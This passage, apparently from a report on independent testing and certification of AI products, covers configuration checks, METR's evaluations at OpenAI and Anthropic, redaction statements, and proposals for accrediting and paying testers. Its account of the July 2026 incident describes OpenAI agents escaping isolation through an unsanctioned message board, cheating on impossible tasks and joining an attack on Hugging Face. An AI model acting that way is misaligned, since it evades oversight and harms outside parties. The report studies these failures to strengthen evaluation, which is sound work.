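Next, the tester compares the list with the test build. An exported settings file is better evidence than an engineer's description, because the people running a test can be wrong about their own set-up. Anthropic discovered that Claude had been on the open internet during several hacking exercises, although it had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. The outside partner that built the exercises had misconfigured them. A model's name in the settings also isn't enough to show which model is running. During Kelly and colleagues' project, Google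 retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A product still set to use the old model would have received the new one without any change to its settings.

The tester should then obtain a copy as a customer would. Qihoo's test settings also turned up in apparently public copies, so a download from the vendor's website may not be enough. It is safer to buy through a reseller or borrow a real shop's installation. If the true success rate is 5 per cent, as it was without the filter, a rerun of 50 attacks has a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If the rate is 1 per cent, the chance is only 39 per cent, and the tester needs about 300 attacks to raise it to 95 per cent. The payment tool should be connected during these attacks. AMTSO likewise prefers tests that run live malware on a computer to tests that only scan files, because running the malware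 is closer to what happens to a victim (*Best Practices for Dynamic Testing*, 2016).

At a minimum, the tester should attack the default, the most common and the weakest permitted configurations. The default is what a new customer gets, and the most common affects the most people. The weakest shows how bad things can get, and its share of the damage may be larger than its share of the traffic. If 5 per cent of attacks succeed whenever the filter is off and each successful attack takes the maximum refund, the configuration with a $500 refund ceiling causes about a fifth of all losses with 1 per cent of the traffic. The weakest settings aren't always obvious, since Kelly and colleagues found that similar models reacted very differently to the same change. A short trial of several candidate configurations can help the tester choose.

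The tester should log every change the vendor makes during testing, with the time, the reason and the person who approved it, and report results from before and after the change. MITRE's label for configuration changes covered part of this. After each change, the tester should repeat the attacks that succeeded and a random sample of those that failed. If the vendor changes the refund agent's instructions on the last day of testing, it should expect to pay for another day.

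If the configurations still don't match, the tester has three options:

- Narrow the scope. The certificate could cover only shops with the filter on and a refund ceiling of $100 or less. This works if shops can easily check their own settings and the vendor repeats the limit wherever it advertises the certificate.
- Report the dispute. If the vendor insists that hardly anyone turns the filter off but won't show the figures, the report can print its claim, the request for evidence and the results for both settings.
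- Refuse. A tester should decline to support a certificate if the vendor withholds the list of configurations altogether, or cannot explain why the purchased copy is much weaker than the test build. The certifier should then refuse to issue one.

The contract has to grant these rights before the work begins, because a vendor has little reason to grant them after seeing a bad result. Better still, the certification scheme would make the steps compulsory for everyone. A tester who asked for usage figures would then be following the rules rather than accusing a client of cheating, and would risk less future business.

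### What a vendor can fairly object to

A vendor may have promised to keep its customers' configurations confidential, and a live shop contains names, addresses and payment details. The tester rarely needs any of this. The share of traffic under each setting does not identify a shop unless one customer dominates a group. In that case, the vendor can give a range, or let the certifier run the query on the vendor's premises and take away only the totals. With the shop's permission, a red-teamer can test a live installation by placing orders under invented names and attacking only those orders.

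Outages and accidental damage are a more serious worry. During AISI's July test, a stranger who had never agreed to take part was harassed. AISI has since tightened control over internet access and begun introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. In October, AISI (2026) argued that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions new security practices for third-party evaluators.

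Testing live systems can still be worthwhile. EU lawmakers decided it was for banks, where a mistake could cost far more than a few wrong refunds. DORA requires firms to control the risks to data and services, and it allows several firms to pool their tests if separate ones might disrupt a supplier's other customers. For the refund agent, the tester could agree on a spending limit, return all the money, avoid the busiest shopping days and give the shop a way to stop the test at once. Attacks that might corrupt order records should be run on an exact copy of the system.

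Vendors can also object that there are too many variants to test. Two filter settings, five refund ceilings, two approval rules, three levels of reasoning and four languages already make 240 combinations. At 5,000 attacks each, the tester would need 1.2 million attacks, and the product would probably change before the work was finished. Certifiers should not require a test of every combination. Three or four well-chosen configurations can cover most of the traffic and the worst case, and the certificate can exclude the rest by name. The vendor can also shorten the list. If it stopped letting shops combine a $500 ceiling with no filter and no human approval, nobody would need to test that combination, and the shops would be safer.

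## What outside evaluators report from work inside AI companies

Some of the fullest public accounts of the terms on which outside testers work come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. METR's work does not certify anything, but its staff have worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe what the companies showed them, what the companies let them publish and what the testers could not establish.

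METR does not present this work as auditing. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The refund agent's vendor can make a claim that is much easier to check, such as that the agent never pays more than $100 without approval, so METR's terms are more useful to a certifier than its findings.

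METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on AI models from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and the other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download. METR normally needs the developer's consent to evaluate a model before its release, just as a tester needs the vendor's consent to see the refund agent's filter rules.

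### METR's rules on money and secrecy

METR gets its funding from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in the relevant report.

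Evaluators can disclose only the conflicts they recognise. The buyers' agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment greatly underestimated how much their role had biased them, and an evaluator who believes that a friendship hasn't affected a report could be just as wrong.

The rules on confidentiality are stricter than those on conflicts of interest. As of February 2026, METR sorted information into six levels of secrecy and gave every unreleased model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers assigned to an unreleased model could see its output. Staff were not to use non-public information to comment on a company, and were to avoid sweeping comparisons between companies except in official communications.

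A company would be unlikely to open its files to an evaluator without rules like these. But under these rules, fewer colleagues can check an evaluator's work, and an evaluator who notices something alarming has to get it into the official report. If the company can redact that report, the evaluator may have no other way to make the finding public.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

Evaluators can learn a lot by giving a model tasks, but they cannot reliably tell from its answers how the company trained it. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, published in August 2025, METR therefore used an "assurance checklist" of facts that only OpenAI could confirm.

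METR's Lucas Sato later listed what METR had redacted from the public version: details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions.

The missing language matters more for a checklist than for a test. A company takes a bigger risk by confirming that it "did not" do something than by confirming that it "is not aware of" having done it. Readers of the public version cannot tell how firm OpenAI's assurances were.

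A checklist for the refund agent might include the vendor's confirmation that the test copy has the same filter rules as the shops' copies, that no part of the product recognises test accounts, and that no new model version is due within 30 days. These answers would help even though they are not test results, because the vendor would have to tell a specific lie to mislead the tester, and the certifier could withdraw the certificate if anyone discovered the lie. The certifier should see the exact questions and answers even if the public does not.

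METR relied on trust again in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotaging its work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR saw Anthropic's report both with and without redactions and thought the redactions were reasonable on balance. But it had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

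### The option of a silent exit

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 came from a joint exercise with four companies. The terms included a "silent exit" option, which let a company withdraw without public notice.

Letting companies withdraw silently makes joining an evaluation less risky for them. A company that expects headlines if it withdraws may refuse to take part, and then the evaluator learns nothing about it. But silent withdrawal also lets companies choose which results the public sees. Suppose six companies join an evaluation and the two with the worst results leave. Readers would see four fairly good results and might take them as typical of the industry, even if the report described those four accurately. A vendor that commissions ten tests and shows only the best one misleads its customers in the same way.

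An evaluator could limit the damage by publishing how many participants started and how many left, without naming them. That works less well in an industry with a handful of leading companies, because readers could guess which ones had left. A certifier with hundreds of applicants would not have this problem. TRUSTe gave a roughly similar figure for applicants that did not earn its seal, but it didn't say how many had withdrawn.

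### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an investigation that OpenAI let them carry out at its premises over three visits totaling six days. Two of the investigators worked for METR, and the third was a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

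OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to a key system that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. But agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

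OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, which was whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It had, because many of its tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was sensible and the answer is useful to anyone who designs such tests, but it also puts part of the blame on the test. A vendor can influence a report by adding questions as well as by excluding them, so it helps that the investigators disclosed OpenAI's request.

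The original plan was a single two-day visit. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The first set held less than a quarter of the final total of about 1,300.

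The investigators corrected some mistakes by reading the additional transcripts. For example, they had assumed that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. The name usually belonged to a coordinator, which gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. A tester who left after two days would have misunderstood who was organising the work.

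To check whether the larger set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing a small part, so they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of that activity. A red team could check the refund agent's logs in a similar way, by picking 100 refunds at random from a shop's bank records and looking for each one in the logs the vendor supplied. If the team found all 100, it could be 95 per cent confident that the logs omitted fewer than about 3 per cent of refunds.

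The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had closed off after the incident. Many of the transcripts they received ran to millions of tokens, too long to read in full, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A tester who uses the vendor's model to grade attacks on the vendor's product takes the same risk. Having a different company's model repeat part of the work could reduce it.

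OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how the main model was trained and used. It commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

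### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. That comes to about 28 weeks of one person's work, compared with less than four at OpenAI. METR again took no payment but accepted free model use.

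Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", which some proposed laws would make compulsory. It wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of payment largely meets the financial condition. It is harder to see how any evaluator could be operationally independent of a company whose offices, data and staff it needs.

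To assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power, staffing and test scores. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

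METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are but cannot fill them from the public evidence. On the main public measure, an index of test scores, progress appears to have been 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. Readers have to accept METR's judgement to settle on a figure of about two, because the range they can check for themselves includes hardly any speed-up.

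Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as hinting that its full case was stronger than the part it could publish. He regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will keep accelerating. But he thinks the redactions were worth accepting if the alternative was no report. He also suggests that Congress demand the full version.

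The access did let METR question Anthropic's public statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though Anthropic also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

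METR was therefore willing to contradict a company that controlled its access. This is only moderate evidence of independence, because the finding may not have been very unwelcome to Anthropic, whose chief executive had been warning publicly since September that AI was accelerating AI research. Publishing a finding that threatened a product launch would be stronger evidence.

### What a redaction statement can and cannot tell readers

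Each of these reports came with some account of what the company had removed, which METR now puts at the top as a redaction statement. Under the agreement with Anthropic, the company could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. With OpenAI, the investigators negotiated wording that described each redaction without revealing the confidential information. If the two sides could not agree on how to describe an important omission, the investigators could use the statement at the top to warn readers about it.

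In another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but had redacted nothing. The lack of redactions may be less impressive than it looks, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight.

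| Work | What the evaluators saw | Company's control over publication | Disclosed redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine OpenAI researchers | Could redact non-public information | None important beyond those noted in the text |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact | None |
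| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Across the three cases, redactions increased with the evaluator's access. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because an evaluator who has seen no secrets has none to redact. A certifier that judged testers by how little the vendor redacted would reward those who had asked for the least access.

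For the refund agent, a tester might write that the vendor had removed from the report the filter's rules and the share of shops that run without the filter. The tester could add that its conclusion about shops with the filter on does not depend on either detail, but that its estimate of the overall risk depends heavily on the share of shops without it. A shop owner would then know which conclusion to trust without seeing what the vendor removed.

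Even with a careful statement about redactions, readers have to rely on the evaluator's opinion of which ones were important. They cannot tell which way the missing evidence points, and METR warned in the Anthropic assessment that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The statement also does not cover evidence the company never showed the evaluator, what the evaluator left out of the draft because the company was sure to object, or how much a softer tone changed the reader's impression. If a company vetoes a whole report, there may be no statement at all.

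### Wanting to be invited back

Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies and that they did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

The honesty inequality, pL ≥ qR, also applies to an unpaid evaluator, but R is then the value of future access instead of future fees. Suppose an evaluator values one more investigation at $1 million of its donors' money, and thinks that a paragraph the company dislikes has a 10 per cent chance of preventing it. The expected loss from including the paragraph is then $100,000, so an evaluator that refuses fees still has a reason to go easy on the company.

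METR also has few companies to turn to if one shuts it out. All 12 of its partnership reports concern models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both, so it is more like the small red-teaming firm with three clients than the large one with 20. But donors and readers value METR for its candour, so it would lose a great deal if it were caught hiding a serious finding.

The harshest critic of the arrangement is probably Gyges (2026), who concludes in the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges argues that free model use is a form of payment, because it is the main product these companies sell, and that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, while a bank cannot remove its regulator. Gyges also notes that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands.

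Free model access does not enrich METR as a fee would when METR uses it only to investigate a company, but it does save METR money when used for general research. The team's small size matters if METR is supposed to watch everything Anthropic does, but two or three people can answer a narrow question well in 11 weeks. The hardest of these objections to answer is the one about removal. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI made a similar point to Axios, saying that what the companies were doing was good but depended on their goodwill.

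Wijk and colleagues argue in defence that it is very valuable to bring in independent researchers early, while a company is still working out what happened. They credit OpenAI's staff with answering questions and collecting data during an unusually busy period. Their own visits support this, because they would have known much less without the second and third invitations. But the visits also support the critics, because OpenAI was free not to send those invitations, and the investigators would then have had to publish what they could learn from 285 transcripts. A certification scheme could give testers a right to the fuller data and refuse the certificate if the company withheld it.

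### Personal ties

Evaluators often know people at the companies they evaluate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

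*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, an Axios article (Curi, 2026), describes two ties between outside evaluators and AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and METR has said that it takes no funding from the leading companies.

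The reply answers the most direct version of the concern, because Christiano was not on the board while the investigators were working. It does not cover the period after publication, when METR may have to correct the report or investigate OpenAI again. METR could assign somebody else to that work. Neither example shows that any conclusion was biased, and much of the Hugging Face report is unflattering to OpenAI.

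AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. A tester who has trained such models knows where to look for problems, and a rule against hiring anyone with friends at a leading company would exclude many of the best candidates. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a large consultancy whose staff probably have fewer friends at AI companies. But Accenture has other services to sell, so unlike METR, it may have commercial reasons to please an AI company.

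This shortage should be less severe in certification of ordinary AI products. Far more people can competently attack a refund agent than can judge whether AI is accelerating AI research, so a certifier can reject a tester whose spouse or former team works for the vendor and still find another.

### OpenAI's terms for paid testers

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 contain more conventional terms for paid assessors, who must get written approval before they publish and must keep the agreement itself confidential.

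The Hugging Face investigators were in a stronger position on both points. OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and it could redact only non-public information. They could also tell readers whether anything important was missing. A paid assessor bound by the published excerpts would need approval even to disclose the approval requirement.

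OpenAI may give that approval readily, and contractors should not be free to publish a working attack as soon as they find it. The clause matters most when the company dislikes a result that contains no secrets, such as a finding that the tested filter is stronger than the one customers have. A certification contract could keep working attacks confidential but let the tester send the whole report to the certifier without the vendor's approval. It could also let the tester tell the public which configuration it tested and which requests for evidence the vendor refused.

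## Rules and proposals for choosing, paying and checking testers

METR and OpenAI's paid assessors work on terms that the companies accepted and could refuse next time. Lawmakers and researchers want to replace some of these voluntary arrangements with rules, but as of early December 2026 very few binding rules specify who must test an AI company's product. Most rules and proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, so the refund agent's vendor could ignore nearly all of them, although a certifier could copy the better provisions.

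### Who selects the tester

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but lets them do it themselves. If the information a developer supplies is insufficient, the European Commission can evaluate the model and appoint independent experts of its own choice to help.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the Act, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate their riskiest models. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed. It can also skip it if it searches early for an evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty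 when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company picks the evaluator and judges who is suitable, so a half-hearted search could end in an exemption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta declined.

In the United States, six AI companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The outside auditor or evaluator must assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but Duball reports in *White House,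 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no date for finishing an audit.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who may do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms qualify, but the accord's text does lack these definitions. Desai also argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped to design the controls it is judging.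 This applies to AIUC, whose staff help vendors close gaps before testing their agents. However, the article praises AIUC's joint offering with the accountants' body, and Schellman audits for AIUC-1.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows that defining independence is not enough. The law, enforced since 2023, requires employers that use certain tools to get a yearly bias audit. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must have no direct financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. But the employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may have had no tool that the law covers, but outsiders could not tell which. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties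 group, cites the law as one that appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour. The Center warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The refund agent's vendor could gain such protection if a court or a customer treated a narrow certificate as proof of reasonable care.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced in June, would have a centre in the Commerce Department license testers as "independent verification organizations". A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a set level of computing power would have to retain a licensed organisation within a year, and again every six months. Licensing should exclude the least competent firms, but a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed firm and, as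 the clause reads, pick again twice a year.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers would not choose their own. Of the proposals discussed here, this is the closest to the reform in Gujarat, where researchers assigned the auditors and paid them from a central pool. Auditors would face little threat of losing a client, and vendors could not commission several official audits and submit the best.

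In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar plan, in which a board would assign credit-rating agencies to certain securities. Congress replaced that provision with a study in the final law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the plan. The clearinghouse would probably meet the same resistance from companies that prefer to choose their own testers.

Other proposals would use the government's own evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three measures before Congress, none of which has become law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, but would also set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous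 models. California lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside the leading developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

Selection rules work less well when there are few testers to choose from. Suppose only five firms can test a payment agent properly, two have worked for its vendor in the past year and one sells a competing product. A neutral clearinghouse would then have only two firms to choose from, and the vendor could guess which it would get. Desai says that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for this reason. The shortage is a weaker objection to assigning testers for ordinary products such as the refund agent.

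### Who pays

No general rule now in force in the United States or the EU stops an AI company from paying its own outside tester. The signatories of the White House accord will hire their own auditors, and under the House draft the developer would "retain" the verification organisation, which normally means paying it.

The House draft would use disclosure to limit the damage. Licensed organisations would report their sources of funding and revenue and have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry. It is hard to see how an organisation could do this if its income came from auditing AI companies. With six developers large enough to need an audit and three licensed organisations, each organisation would have two clients on average and would lose about half its income if one left. The regulator would have to decide how much client money an organisation could take and still be independent,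 perhaps by capping each client's share of revenue.

The EU Code's stricter definition requires an independent external evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This excludes a tester that relies on one client's fees for its income, but it is arguable whether a single ordinary fee creates dependence.

The Federation's clearinghouse would raise money through fees that companies opt into, so it would have less to spend if large vendors stayed out. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 vendors of AI agents have combined annual revenue of $1 billion and pay 1 per cent of it. That $10 million would buy 100 tests a year at $100,000 each, enough to test every vendor once every two years. If the ten largest vendors earn 80 per cent of the revenue and leave, the remaining $2 million would buy 20 tests a year for 190 vendors, or one each in nearly ten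 years. Vendors that expect bad results also have the most reason to leave. A compulsory levy would solve both problems, but it would need a law.

Small companies have the strongest complaint about cost. Desai warns that if assurance is too expensive for them, there will be gaps across the market. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lightest frontier audit would cost $300,000 or more, which is at least 15 per cent of revenue for a start-up with $2 million a year. A test of one refund agent should cost much less, but even $100,000 would be 5 per cent of that revenue, compared with 1 per cent under the levy in the example. Under the levy, larger vendors would subsidise their small competitors' tests, and might reasonably object. A certifier could also test fewer configurations to reduce the cost, and state the narrower scope.

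Testers could also be paid with public money. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), also from the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the government's standards for evaluating frontier models. One of Liu's candidates is a centre run by MITRE. The centres' agreements with their sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so they depend on those agencies rather than on developers' fees, and might hesitate to contradict them. Public funding would therefore suit a tester judging a private company better than one judging its own sponsor.

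### Who checks the tester

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The Board, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, inspects accounting firms' work and can punish them. A similar body for AI would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke a tester's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, donors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

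Such a body would mainly raise the chance that somebody exposes a lenient report. It would not by itself stop vendors from paying their testers, since American public companies still choose and pay their accountants. It would also have to keep its inspection plans secret. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Board planned to inspect, partly from staff who had moved from the Board to KPMG. KPMG could then improve the paperwork for those audits in advance. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, which also covered cheating on training exams. A red-teaming firm that knew which of its engagements would get a back-check could do the same.

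The House draft includes some of these powers. The regulator could order an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which amounts to a back-check. But the developer must "obtain" the audit, and the clause does not require a different organisation to do it, so the first organisation could end up confirming its own work.

The draft's penalties could also discourage corrections. The regulator would have to revoke an organisation's licence if it found that models the organisation had verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable levels of safety. Yet the organisation must report within seven days if it determines that one of its earlier findings no longer holds, and it might lose its licence as a result. The regulator could avoid this by separating cases where the model changed after the audit from cases where the organisation missed something, and by being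 more lenient with organisations that report problems themselves.

In September 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*. The department planned to form a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assurance firms need from their clients. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It left professional certification for later because it considered the methods and standards still immature.

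That order makes some sense, because accrediting testers against poor standards would give them authority they had not earned. But a voluntary code gives a tester little protection from a vendor that can hire a less scrupulous tester instead. The code would work better if certifiers accepted reports only from testers who had signed it and expelled those who broke it.

A single public body can also fail in ways that a market of private testers would not. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency helps set a classified standard for AI models' hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch mistakes. Companies might also gain influence over a single body by lobbying it, or by hiring its staff as KPMG did.

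Politicians could also put pressure on the clearinghouse. The Federation's proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and gives this as one reason to use private auditors under government oversight. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body that controls accreditation, money and assignments, so anyone who captured it could influence every audit. Separating those powers would reduce the danger. For example, one body could assign testers while another ran the back-checks and published how often each tester's findings held up.

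### Who controls access and publication

How much confidence an audit deserves depends largely on what the company let the auditor see. Brundage and colleagues express this through four AI Assurance Levels. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on the company's information and move from mostly describing the properties of a particular system to examining the whole organisation. An audit at the top level could rule out significant deception by the company.

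Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. For the refund agent, a first-level tester might have to accept the vendor's word about the filter rules, while a fourth-level tester could be confident that no hidden rule recognised test accounts. The many authors include staff of AIUC, METR and the testing company UL Solutions, so some potential auditors helped write the proposal, though not every author endorses all of it.

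Printing the audit level on a certificate would help buyers, who now often see only that an outside test took place. It could also mislead them, because a shop may learn less from a second-level audit of an unusual configuration than from a first-level audit of the configuration it uses.

The House draft would give verification organisations a legal right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Developers could impose security and confidentiality rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information. The auditor's report would have to describe any material limit on scope, access or information. This clause would require disclosures similar to those METR negotiates for. The report would go to the regulator, so customers might not see these disclosures.

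The EU Code gives testers more freedom to publish than OpenAI's contract excerpts do. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish, provided the evaluators follow rules on safety, confidential data and disclosure. A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, or longer in exceptional cases if publishing would materially increase the risk. A certification scheme could adopt the same limit, which would give vendors time to fix a flaw without letting them suppress the findings.

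California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires much less. A large developer must publish its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model, but it does not have to hire any. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) nevertheless expects California's decisions on implementing the law to influence AI governance worldwide.

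Some secrecy is justified, because a vendor that knows the test questions can prepare for them, as Tencent did. But secret criteria also prevent outsiders from noticing a weak test. In September 2026 a coalition of AI policy advocates wrote to President Trump, asking his administration to publish the framework for government reviews of frontier models under the June order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Companies outside the briefings could also struggle to decide whether to take part in a review whose terms they had not seen, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A regulator could publish the categories of attack, the rules on independence and the pass mark, while keeping the individual attacks secret.

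### Which measures deal with the configuration

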